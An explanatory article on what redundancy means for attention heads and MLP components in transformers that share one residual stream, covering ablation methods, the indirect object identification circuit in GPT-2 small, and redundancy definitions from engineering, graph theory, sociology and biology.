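# What redundancy means when transformer components share one residual stream

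## How transformer components communicate through one running sum

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. It has hundreds of parts, mostly attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which each read a shared vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. Researchers who study these networks often find several parts that seem to do the same job, or a part they can delete with almost no loss in performance, and they call this redundancy. The word comes from engineering, where it suggests a second pump or a spare cable. Its meaning is less obvious when every part adds its output to the same sum.

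### From token to score

Take GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and about 124 million parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, the embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's place in the text. This is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer then adds to the stream twice, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, gives the update for this architecture, which in two steps is

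$$x'_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)), \qquad x_{l+1} = x'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x'_l)).$$

Layer normalization (LN) shifts and rescales a vector to a standard size, so that a component gets an input of similar magnitude however large the stream has grown. It changes only the copy that the component receives, not the stream itself.

Attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) breaks this into three steps. First, the head multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix, which in GPT-2 small reduces 768 numbers to 64. Then it takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors over the current and earlier positions. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix, which brings it back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the stream. The head computes the weights, called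 its attention pattern, by comparing a query from the receiving position with keys from the positions it might draw from.

The original description of the transformer stacks the short vectors of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding the results:

$$\left[W_O^{1}, W_O^{2}, \dots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = \sum_i W_O^{i}\, r^{i}.$$

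The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, so none of them receives the others' outputs, and each adds its own term to the running sum.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of the normalized stream $z$ with a fixed reading direction $w$, applies a nonlinear function $\varphi$ to the result, and adds $\varphi(w \cdot z)\,c$ to the stream, where $c$ is a fixed writing direction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, so a neuron is a component. Depending on the question, one can instead treat the whole MLP layer as the component.

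After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector once more. The unembedding matrix then turns it into a score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Reading and writing

No step in the update multiplies or overwrites the old stream. Each one only adds, so the whole computation at a position unrolls into a single sum:

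$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{l,j} a_{l,j} + \sum_{l} m_l .$$

Here $e$ is the embedding (with its position vector), $a_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. For GPT-2 small, the sum has 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 vectors, leaving aside some constant bias terms. These vectors are not independent, because each head and MLP computes its output from a stream that already contains the earlier outputs. In some models, such as the Pythia family, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input instead of taking turns, but the final vector is still a sum.

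A component writes to the stream by adding a vector to it, and reads from it by taking a linear projection, which means computing dot products between the stream and the component's own learned directions. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and held the value (2, 1). If a component writes (0, 3), the stream becomes (2, 4). A later component that reads along (0, 1) now gets 4 instead of 1. Another that reads along (1, 0) is unaffected, because it gets 2 either way.

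Nothing in the vector (0, 3) marks it as meant for the first reader. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel in which any component's output can influence any later component, whether in the next layer or ten layers later. This is called broadcasting, because a write is available to every later component rather than addressed to a particular one.

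A write also stays in the sum until something cancels it. In the example, the 3 remains until some component adds (0, −3). Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain components cancel earlier writes this way. Some MLP neurons have a writing direction nearly opposite to their reading direction, so they subtract what they detect, and some attention heads appear to do something similar. In practice, later components also respond to an early write and rework it heavily. Oskin trained a model on the GPT-2 small architecture and found that a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths.

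Some transformers now have several residual streams instead of one. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still calls the plain residual connection the backbone of modern large language models, but builds on designs that keep several parallel streams and mix them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts one such design, and the model's Flash version has four streams (*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, 2026). According to *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026), most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly.

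### Direct and total effects

Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum as well. The one obstacle is the last normalization, which divides by a number $\sigma$ that depends on the whole stream. If $\sigma$ stays at the value it had on the original run, then, up to a constant,

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i C_i \cdot w_t ,$$

where $C_i$ is the write of component $i$ and $w_t$ is the direction that the unembedding assigns to token $t$, with the fixed weights of the normalization folded in. The term for component $i$ is its direct effect on token $t$. It measures what the write adds to the score by itself, without passing through anything later.

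A component's total effect is how far the score moves when we replace its output and let everything after it recompute. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes both the total and direct effects in the language of causal inference. To measure the direct effect, we change one component's output and hold all the others at their original values.

In a toy example that ignores normalization, the embedding contributes 1 to the right answer's score and head A contributes 4. Component B, in a later layer, reads A's output and adds half of A's contribution, or 2, which brings the score to 7. A's direct effect is 4. Setting A's output to zero also removes B's contribution, so the score falls to 1. The total effect of removing A is −6, larger in size than its direct effect because B depended on A.

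Removing a component can also have a smaller effect than its direct effect suggests. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with a head whose direct effect is 0.5 but whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components write something different once the head's output is gone. McGrath and colleagues found that removal hurt less than the direct effect implied for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They had expected it to hurt at least as much, because removal might also disrupt later components. A researcher who calls a component "important" therefore has to specify whether they mean its direct effect or the effect of removing it.

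### Three ways to remove a component

Removing a component, commonly called ablation, means replacing its output with another value, since the sum needs a value there. Three replacements are most common in the literature. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt, usually chosen at random.

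Suppose head A from the toy case writes 3, 0 and 0 on three reference prompts, so that its mean is 1.

| Value in place of A's output | A adds | B adds | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| Mean of the reference prompts | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −4.5 |
| Resample from the first reference prompt | 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| Resample from the second or third | 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 |

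The total effect of one head can thus be anywhere between −1.5 and −6. The three possible resamples average to −4.5, the same as mean ablation, but only because this toy network is linear. In real networks, the two values may differ. Single resamples are also noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used patches from 15 alternative prompts.

Zero is the most criticized replacement for a component's output, though it seems the natural choice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is arbitrary. Later components may have come to rely on a head's average output as a constant, so removing it would disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model pruned using zero ablation had to keep more of its components to perform well. The suggested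 reason is that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones into unfamiliar states.

Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its usual range, but they don't remove everything. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and preserve the information that is constant, so what they remove depends on the choice of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a problem that can occur when researchers compute a separate mean for each token position. If only one prompt is long enough to reach a position, the mean there is that prompt's own value, and the ablation leaves it unchanged.

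### The indirect object identification task

Most of the evidence about redundant heads goes back to one task in one model. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated its sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

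The main score is the logit difference, which here is the logit of the correct name, "Mary", minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally doesn't change the score. The average difference across 100,000 examples was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3 percent of cases.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure through 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Heads are usually labeled by layer and then head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

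| Group | Heads | Where it acts | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Detect the same repetition by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
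| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Attend to the name and write against it |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The groups communicate through the stream. A previous-token head writes a trace of "John" into the stream at "went". At the second "John", an induction head attends to "went" because of that trace and writes a signal that points back to the first "John". Duplicate-token heads write a similar signal more directly. The S-inhibition heads ("S" is for subject) move this signal to the last position, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend more to "Mary" than to "John".

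Wang and colleagues tested what this signal contains by inserting the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original run. The logit difference was approximately $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$. $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the signal gives the true position of the first "John" and −1 when it gives the position of "Mary" instead. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 when the signal carries the name "John", −1 when it carries "Mary", and 0 when it carries an unrelated name. So the model relies more than twice as much on the repeated name's position as on its identity.

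"Interpretability in the Wild" introduced path patching to find the heads that directly affect the answer. The method runs the model on an IOI sentence, replaces one head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and holds every other head at its original output. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The MLPs were recomputed, so this "direct effect" includes a head's effects through the MLPs and is somewhat broader than the definition given earlier.

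Wang and colleagues also checked what the name movers copy. When given a name, each of the three heads put that name among its top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The purpose of the negative name movers is less certain. They speculate that these heads make the model's prediction less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong.

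Mean-ablating every head outside the 26-head circuit preserved 87 percent of the original logit difference. "Interpretability in the Wild" lists several gaps in this account, including the role of the MLPs, which it mostly does not examine. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards.

It is still the standard test case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the list of backup heads to evaluate a method for finding backups. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) ran group ablations on the same heads, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared the released GPT-2 small with five copies that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. Li and Subramani studied the task, but not the old circuit, in newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

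The IOI circuit is a useful test case because other researchers had already established which answer to expect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives this as its reason for testing a theory on the circuit after developing it on models about a hundred times larger. But the circuit is also well known, which makes it less suitable for testing AI agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 names heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers and 10.7 as a negative name mover, so an agent that "discovers" this circuit may only be repeating what it learned in training.

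Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers in the same layer that attend to the same name and raise the same logit. The intact model uses both, and their outputs add up, even though they look like two copies of one part. Head 9.0 looks much less like a copy, since it contributes little while the name movers are working, yet it is one of the heads that fill in for them. These cases raise the question of when one component duplicates another and when it can replace it.

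## What redundancy means in networks with separate channels

Engineers, mathematicians, sociologists and biologists have defined when one part of a network duplicates or can replace another. Most of their definitions are decades older than the transformer. They differ enough that the same network can be highly redundant under one and not redundant at all under another.

### Spare parts

Engineers duplicate a critical part so that the system keeps working if one copy fails. Two pumps that can each drain a basement are in parallel, because the basement stays dry as long as either one works. A pump and its only power cable are in series, because losing either one stops the pumping. *The Reliability of K Out of N Systems*, a 1983 paper by Philip Boland and Frank Proschan, covers both cases with one definition. A k-out-of-n system has n independent components and works if and only if at least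 k of them work. A parallel system is 1-out-of-n and a series system is n-out-of-n.

Independence means that the failure of one component makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely, so the probabilities multiply. If each of two components fails with probability $q = 0.1$, the system fails with probability

$$\text{parallel: } q^2 = 0.01, \qquad \text{series: } 1-(1-q)^2 = 0.19.$$

Some aircraft have three flight-control computers that vote, so two good ones can overrule a faulty one. With the same $q$ (far too high for a real aircraft), this 2-out-of-3 system would fail with probability $3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 0.028$.

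A flood is much more likely if the pumps' failures are not independent. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a power cut that stops both pumps. The probability of a flood rises from 0.01 to $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 0.03$. A third pump on the same supply would only reduce it to about 0.021.

Spares with unequal reliabilities can protect a system better than identical ones. Boland and Proschan proved that if a system needs at least $k$ of its $n$ independent components to work, and every component's reliability is at least $(k-1)/(n-1)$, making the reliabilities unequal while keeping their average the same never lowers the system's reliability. Two independent parallel pumps that each work 90 percent of the time fail together with probability 0.01. If one works 99 percent of the time and the other 81 percent, the probability falls to $0.01 \times 0.19 = 0.0019$.

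Reliability theory also usually assumes that repairing a component never makes the system worse. This assumption fails for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, because disrupting either negative name mover raised the logit difference.

### Separate routes

In graph theory, redundancy is about routes. Picture a network in which a source s has links to a, b and c. Nodes a and b both lead to d, and nodes c and d both lead to the target t. There are three paths from s to t:

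- s, a, d, t
- s, b, d, t
- s, c, t

The first two paths both need d, so neither can serve as a backup if d fails. Two paths are disjoint if they have no intermediate node in common, and this network has at most two disjoint paths. A minimum cut is the smallest set of intermediate nodes whose removal separates s from t. Here it is {c, d}, which also has two nodes.

Karl Menger proved in 1927 that, for any two nodes without a direct link in a finite network, the largest number of disjoint paths between them equals the size of the minimum cut. A similar theorem holds for cutting links instead of nodes. Half of the proof is easy. Removing a node breaks at most one of the disjoint paths, so a cut needs at least one node per path. The harder half is showing that there are always as many disjoint paths as there are nodes in the minimum cut.

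A later theorem, max-flow min-cut, extends this to links with different capacities. The maximum flow from source to target equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links that separates them. If the link from d to t can carry 5 units, the link from c to t can carry 1, and the other links have enough capacity not to limit the flow, then 6 units can reach t. Losing d reduces the flow five times as much as losing c, which a count of two disjoint paths doesn't show.

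Path counts also don't account for how a node combines its inputs. *Node-independent elementary signaling modes* (2016) raises this objection about signaling networks in cells, where components and paths can depend on each other. Suppose a signal reaches protein T by two disjoint paths, one through A and one through B. If T switches on when either A or B is on, either path is enough. But if T needs both, removing A alone stops the signal, even though the minimum cut in the graph is still two. The paper therefore counts elementary signaling modes, which are minimal sets of nodes that can carry the signal on their own. This example has two separate modes if T needs only one input, but a single mode containing both A and B if T needs both.

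### Equivalent positions and redundant contacts

Sociologists have asked when two people have the same place in a network. Lorrain and White (1971), in *Structural Equivalence of Individuals in Social Networks*, call persons a and b structurally equivalent if, for every type of relation M and every person x,

$$a\,M\,x \iff b\,M\,x \qquad \text{and} \qquad x\,M\,a \iff x\,M\,b.$$

Lorrain and White call two people, a and b, "substitutable" within the structure if they relate to everyone in exactly the same ways.

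One example is a hierarchy of five people. Person 1 is directly above 2 and 5, and person 2 is directly above 3 and 4. If only these direct ties count, 3 and 4 are structurally equivalent, because they have the same superior and no subordinates. Persons 2 and 5 also share a superior, but only 2 has subordinates, so neither can take the other's place.

Lorrain and White say that in most social networks no two people satisfy this condition until the researcher merges some types of relation into broader ones. Whether two people are equivalent therefore depends on how much detail the description keeps, and the same is true of attention heads. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are equivalent if we describe them only as attending to the name and copying it, but not if we include their exact weights.

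Ronald Burt's 1992 book *Structural Holes* looks at the network from one person's position instead. Two of that person's contacts are redundant if they lead to the same people and so tend to bring the same information. Burt gives two signs of this: the contacts have a strong tie to each other, or they have the same contacts themselves. R Project's *measure holes*, a page of software documentation, gives Steven Borgatti's simplified formula for the first sign. If a person has n contacts with t ties among them, the redundancy is $2t/n$, which is the average number of ties that each contact has to the others. The "effective size" of the person's network is $n - 2t/n$. For someone with four contacts:

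| Ties among the contacts | Redundancy | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 (everyone knows everyone) | 3 | 1 |

Burt treats redundancy as inefficient, because keeping up four friendships takes time, and if the four friends all know each other, they may bring no more news than one would. An engineer might value the three extra contacts as backups.

It is also easy to measure something other than what the definition describes. Most empirical research on Burt's theory uses another of his measures, called constraint. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* shows that constraint is a poor measure of the gaps between contacts that the theory is about. Instead, it reliably captures simpler facts about pairs of people.

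### Identical parts and different parts

Biologists distinguish redundancy, in which identical elements perform the same function, from degeneracy, in which structurally different elements can do so. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally explained the difference in 2001. A boat with two identical engines has redundancy, while a boat with sails and oars has degeneracy. The genetic code is a standard biological example of degeneracy, since several different triplets of DNA letters can stand for the same amino acid. According to *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper about the immune system, Edelman tried to apply the concept of degeneracy to 22 phenomena, from the genetic code to human communication.

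Edelman had already tried to measure degeneracy in 1999, with Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns. They simulated small neural systems, perturbed groups of elements, and used information theory to measure how strongly each group affected the output. Degeneracy was low when every element had its own separate effect, and also when many elements were only spares, with the same effect and no others. It was high when many elements could affect the output in a similar way and could also have effects of their own.

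*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) uses degeneracy to explain why two brain lesions together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose losing region A lowers a patient's test score by 2 points and losing region B lowers it by 3, but losing both lowers it by 20. One would expect this if A and B can each support the same ability, because the ability disappears only once both are gone. Two identical pumps that back each other up would show the same pattern, so the extra damage suggests that A and B can cover for each other but doesn't show whether they do the job in the same way.

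### A feedforward network without shortcuts

A plain feedforward neural network fits these definitions fairly well. Each layer computes

$$h^{(l)} = \varphi\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the list of the layer's outputs, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights, $b^{(l)}$ is a list of constants and $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function. The only input is the output of the layer before. A unit's outgoing links are therefore a single column of the next weight matrix, and anyone can list them. Setting the entry $W^{(l)}_{ji}$ to zero cuts the link from unit i to unit j.

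Menger's theorem applies directly. A fully connected network with layers of 4, 3, 2 and 4 units has $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = 96$ paths from an input unit to an output unit. But every path goes through the layer with two units, so at most two paths can be disjoint, and removing those two units disconnects the input from the output. A skip connection around that layer would keep them connected, and a transformer has one around every attention and MLP layer.

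The counterpart of structural equivalence is a pair of units in the same layer with the same incoming weights, constants and outgoing weights. Both units give the same output on every input, so deleting either one and doubling the other's outgoing weights would leave the network's behavior unchanged. Degeneracy is also possible. In an image classifier, one unit might respond to whiskers and another to pointed ears, and both might raise the score for "cat".

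Whether such units can serve as spares depends on the unit that receives their outputs. Suppose this unit has three on-off inputs of equal weight and switches on when at least k are on, which makes it a k-out-of-3 system. If k is 1, any one input is enough, but if k is 3, losing any input stops the unit from switching on. The wiring is the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't appear in a graph of the network.

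Most modern networks use graded outputs instead of on-off ones, which makes "spare" harder to define. If two equivalent units each add 2 to a later unit's input, removing one lowers their joint contribution from 4 to 2. The remaining unit doesn't make up for the loss, even though it is a perfect copy, so the system ends up somewhere between working as before and failing.

### Four shared assumptions

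In their simplest forms, these definitions rely on four assumptions:

1. Channels are separate, so one can list what sends a signal along each channel and what receives it.
2. Removing a channel removes its own signal and nothing else.
3. The other parts do not change in response.
4. Whether A can replace B does not depend on what else is running.

The pipes in a plumbing system and the links in a graph can be listed one by one. In a feedforward network, a researcher can zero one weight to stop a signal from reaching one receiver while every other receiver still gets it. If a network has no separate links to cut, it's unclear what a channel count or a minimum cut would measure.

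The assumption about clean removal is also easy to check in a feedforward network. Cutting the link from i to j changes j's input by exactly $W_{ji}h_i$ and leaves the inputs to the other units in j's layer unchanged. Lorrain and White thought social networks were different because social ties often create or eliminate other ties, whereas only the designer changes the branches of an electric circuit. Their five-person hierarchy has 21 distinct types of relation, counting indirect ones such as "superior of a superior", and deleting person 2 leaves five. A removal can also destroy less than the diagram suggests, because an established indirect tie may survive the departure of the person in the middle.

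When one part fails, the remaining parts sometimes respond. A pump that has to do the work of two may wear out faster, and a standby pump starts only when the main one stops. Engineers install a switch that detects the failure and starts the standby pump, and they can include that switch in the reliability calculation as another part that might break. Biological networks have no clearly identified switch of this kind. In 2006, Ay and Krakauer proposed splitting the robustness of such a network into two quantities, how much a node contributes to the network's function and how much that function changes after the node is removed and the network has reconfigured itself. This resembles the distinction between a component's direct effect and the effect of ablating it.

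A feedforward network satisfies this third assumption within a layer. The other units in the layer receive nothing from the removed unit, so their outputs stay the same. Units in later layers can change, and their changes may reduce the damage, but they can't bypass the removed unit's layer because everything they receive has already passed through it. The assumption can be checked in another network by recording what the other components write before and after a removal.

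The last assumption is about swapping parts. Let $\phi$ be 1 if the system works and 0 if it doesn't. Then A and B are interchangeable if

$$\phi(A \text{ on}, B \text{ off}, \text{rest}) = \phi(A \text{ off}, B \text{ on}, \text{rest})$$

for every possible state of the rest. All k-out-of-n systems satisfy this, because only the number of working parts matters. It doesn't follow that B is dispensable. In a 2-out-of-3 system, losing B is harmless if A and C both work and fatal if C has already failed, but A and B are interchangeable in either case.

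Degeneracy is the exception, because Edelman and Gally allowed that structurally different elements might do the same thing in one context and different things in another. For example, oars and sails can both move a boat when there is wind, but only the oars can move it on a calm day.

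## Why a shared sum has no separate channels

All of these definitions start from a list of channels, or of parts that send signals along them. In a transformer, every component adds to the same vector and every later component receives the total, so we have to decide what counts as a channel before we can write such a list. Different choices give very different numbers of spare routes for the same model. The route counts and small numerical examples in this argument are original derivations from the update equations, not published results.

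### Two counts for one model

Suppose n components run one after another at a single token position. Li and Subramani use the standard graph of circuit research, which links each component to every later one that its output can influence. The embedding then has a direct link to the output and a two-step route through each of the n components. No two of these routes share an intermediate node, so the graph has n + 1 disjoint routes.

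The alternative is to draw the stream itself. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a paper about uncertainty in language models, describes the stream as "the unique channel" between components. In a drawing that follows this description, the stream's value after each component is a node. Every route from the embedding to the output passes through all of these nodes, so no two routes are disjoint, and removing any one node disconnects the model.

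For GPT-2 small, the first drawing also depends on what counts as a component:

| Drawing of GPT-2 small at one position | Disjoint routes |
|---|---|
| Writer-to-reader links, with whole attention and MLP layers as components | 25 |
| Writer-to-reader links, with heads and MLP layers as components | 157 |
| Writer-to-reader links, with heads and neurons as components | 37,009 |
| Stream values as nodes | 1 |

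All four rows describe the same arithmetic on the same numbers. In the first drawing, the third component receives the embedding and two earlier writes along three links and adds them up. In the second, it receives their sum along one link.

Each number in a feedforward layer's output comes from one unit. Merging the whole layer into a single node would also give a count of one, but it would hide the distinction between those units. In the stream, however, each of the 768 numbers can contain contributions from every earlier component.

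The two drawings correspond to different experiments, both of which can be done in software. Overwriting the stream at some depth removes a node from the second drawing and destroys everything written so far. Subtracting one component's write from the input of one later component cuts a single link in the first drawing. Neither experiment shows that the n + 1 routes can replace each other. In an attention-only model, the direct route takes the embedding straight to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that this route can only affect predictions based on the current token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a true 1-out-of-25 system, it would be enough on its own.

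Attention across positions changes both counts. In the prompt about Mary and John, "Mary" comes 12 tokens before the final "to", where the model makes its prediction, and only attention heads can move the name there. The writer-to-reader drawing therefore has 144 disjoint routes from the embedding of "Mary" to the final score, one through each head at the last position. The MLPs at that position add no disjoint routes, because the name reaches them only after a head has moved it there.

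In the stream drawing, each position now has its own stream. Halfway through the network, cutting "Mary" off from the prediction takes 13 removals, one at each position from "Mary" to "to", because a head may have copied the name to any of them. After the last attention layer, one removal is enough again.

One head can also move information that an earlier head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, since it has its own attention pattern, the product of the two original patterns. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 chains of three. The number of possible combinations is a poor guide to how many a model uses, since virtual heads contributed little in the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues tested. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

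### A sum does not record who wrote what

If components A and B write the vectors $a$ and $b$, a later reader with weights $w$ receives

$$w\cdot(a+b) = w\cdot a + w\cdot b.$$

Suppose component A writes (3, 1) to the residual stream and component B writes (1, 2), so their sum is (4, 3). If A had written (0, 3) and B had written (4, 0), the sum would be the same. Every component after both of them, including nonlinear ones, would then receive the same input and produce the same output. Only a component that runs between A and B would receive a different input.

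Opposite writes can cancel completely. If component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (−3, 0), later components receive what they would have if neither had run. A researcher can still record the two writes and compute a direct effect for each, but the model doesn't store them separately.

An ordinary feedforward neuron also sums its inputs, but it has a separate weight for every unit in the previous layer, while a component reading the residual stream has only one weight per dimension. If A and B write in the same direction, no choice of weights $w$ picks up A and ignores B.

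A reader can weight the writers independently only if their directions are linearly independent, and GPT-2 small's residual stream can hold at most 768 such directions. The first MLP layer alone has 3,072 neurons, so their writing directions cannot all be linearly independent. The ratio of neurons to dimensions is higher in deeper models. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

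Because components share one sum, whether one can replace another also depends on which component reads the result. Suppose A writes (3, 1) and another component, C, can write (3, −5) instead. A reader along (1, 0) gets 3 from either, so C is a perfect substitute for that reader, but a reader along (0, 1) gets −5 instead of 1. A neuron in GPT-2 small reads one direction, which leaves 767 dimensions in which a substitute may differ from the original without changing the neuron's dot product. A head reads at most 192 directions, 64 each for its queries, keys and values, leaving at least 576. Layer normalization complicates this slightly, because a write in an unread direction still changes the scale of the whole vector.

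### Subspaces as channels

Components can avoid interacting by using different directions. A head in GPT-2 small reads and writes only 64 dimensions at a time, and Elhage and colleagues argue that heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces and not interact. A subspace that one component writes to and another reads from would then work like a private channel between them.

The strength of such a wire follows from the weights. If the output matrix of an earlier layer is $W_O^1$ and the input matrix of a later one is $W_I^2$, their product

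$$W_I^2\,W_O^1$$

says how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this matrix virtual weights. They exist for any two layers, however far apart. In a two-dimensional stream, a neuron that writes along (0, 3) has a virtual weight of 3 to a reader along (0, 1) and 0 to a reader along (1, 0).

The residual stream has too few dimensions to give every head a private subspace of full size. Only 12 subspaces of 64 dimensions can be mutually perpendicular in 768 dimensions, which is enough for one layer's heads but not for all 144, so private subspaces would have to be much smaller.

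To measure how strongly two heads connect, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score. It is the size of the product of the two heads' matrices divided by the sizes of the matrices themselves:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_2, W_1) = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F},$$

where the size $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. $W_1$ describes what the earlier head moves, and $W_2$ describes how the later head uses its input. There are separate scores for the later head's queries, keys and values.

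Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that, in GPT-2 small, the score wasn't reliably higher for pairs of heads known to interact than for random pairs. The signal became much clearer when they used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. One piece of the S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average piece when paired with the name mover 9.9.

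Merullo and colleagues found that deleting the top-scoring piece from a single S-inhibition head generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to the correct name by 7 to 14 percent, though head 7.3 was an exception. They could also move the name mover's attention between the first and second name, whatever the names were, by replacing a head's output with different points along one line. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used two dimensions to communicate with the S-inhibition heads. But they found no similar channel from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, even though this is one of the best-established interactions between heads.

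A narrow channel can run out of room for distinct signals. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing object. Three pieces from the S-inhibition heads spanned a space in which different regions made the name mover head attend to different objects. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. When the researchers moved the signal to a suitable region by hand, accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64 to 86 percent. The same intervention on eight-object lists gave an accuracy of about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on four-object lists.

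Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare whole subspaces instead. They argue that the composition score gives too much weight to the few directions in which a head's matrices are largest. Their measure uses only the angles between the subspaces:

$$\mathrm{PK}(S,S') = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

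Here $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a direction in $S$ and a direction in $S'$, $\theta_2$ is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The projection kernel is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If two subspaces share ten mutually perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the overlap to expect between random subspaces. For GPT-2 small, their formula gives a mean of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so two unrelated heads still overlap by about a twelfth of the maximum. The model would have to learn full separation, and the interesting pairs are those whose overlap is far from 5.3 rather than far from zero. The comparison needs some care, because even the trained pairings closest to random had a different spread from the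 one the formula predicts.

The projection kernel recovered more of the IOI circuit than the composition score. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and checked whether heads with known roles came near the top. On a measure where 1 is perfect and a random ranking should get roughly 0.25, the projection kernel scored 0.395 on average and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel did worse on the links into later heads' values, where three other similarity measures beat it. It also gave low scores to some links that Wang and colleagues reported, including the links from the duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of an S-inhibition head.

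Its successes show that several heads can write to an aligned subspace, and any head aligned with it can read from it. S-inhibition head 8.10 scored highly with name mover 9.6 and with the backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6, so the same write is available to all three. Several S-inhibition heads also have pieces that align with name mover 9.9, which receives their combined signal.

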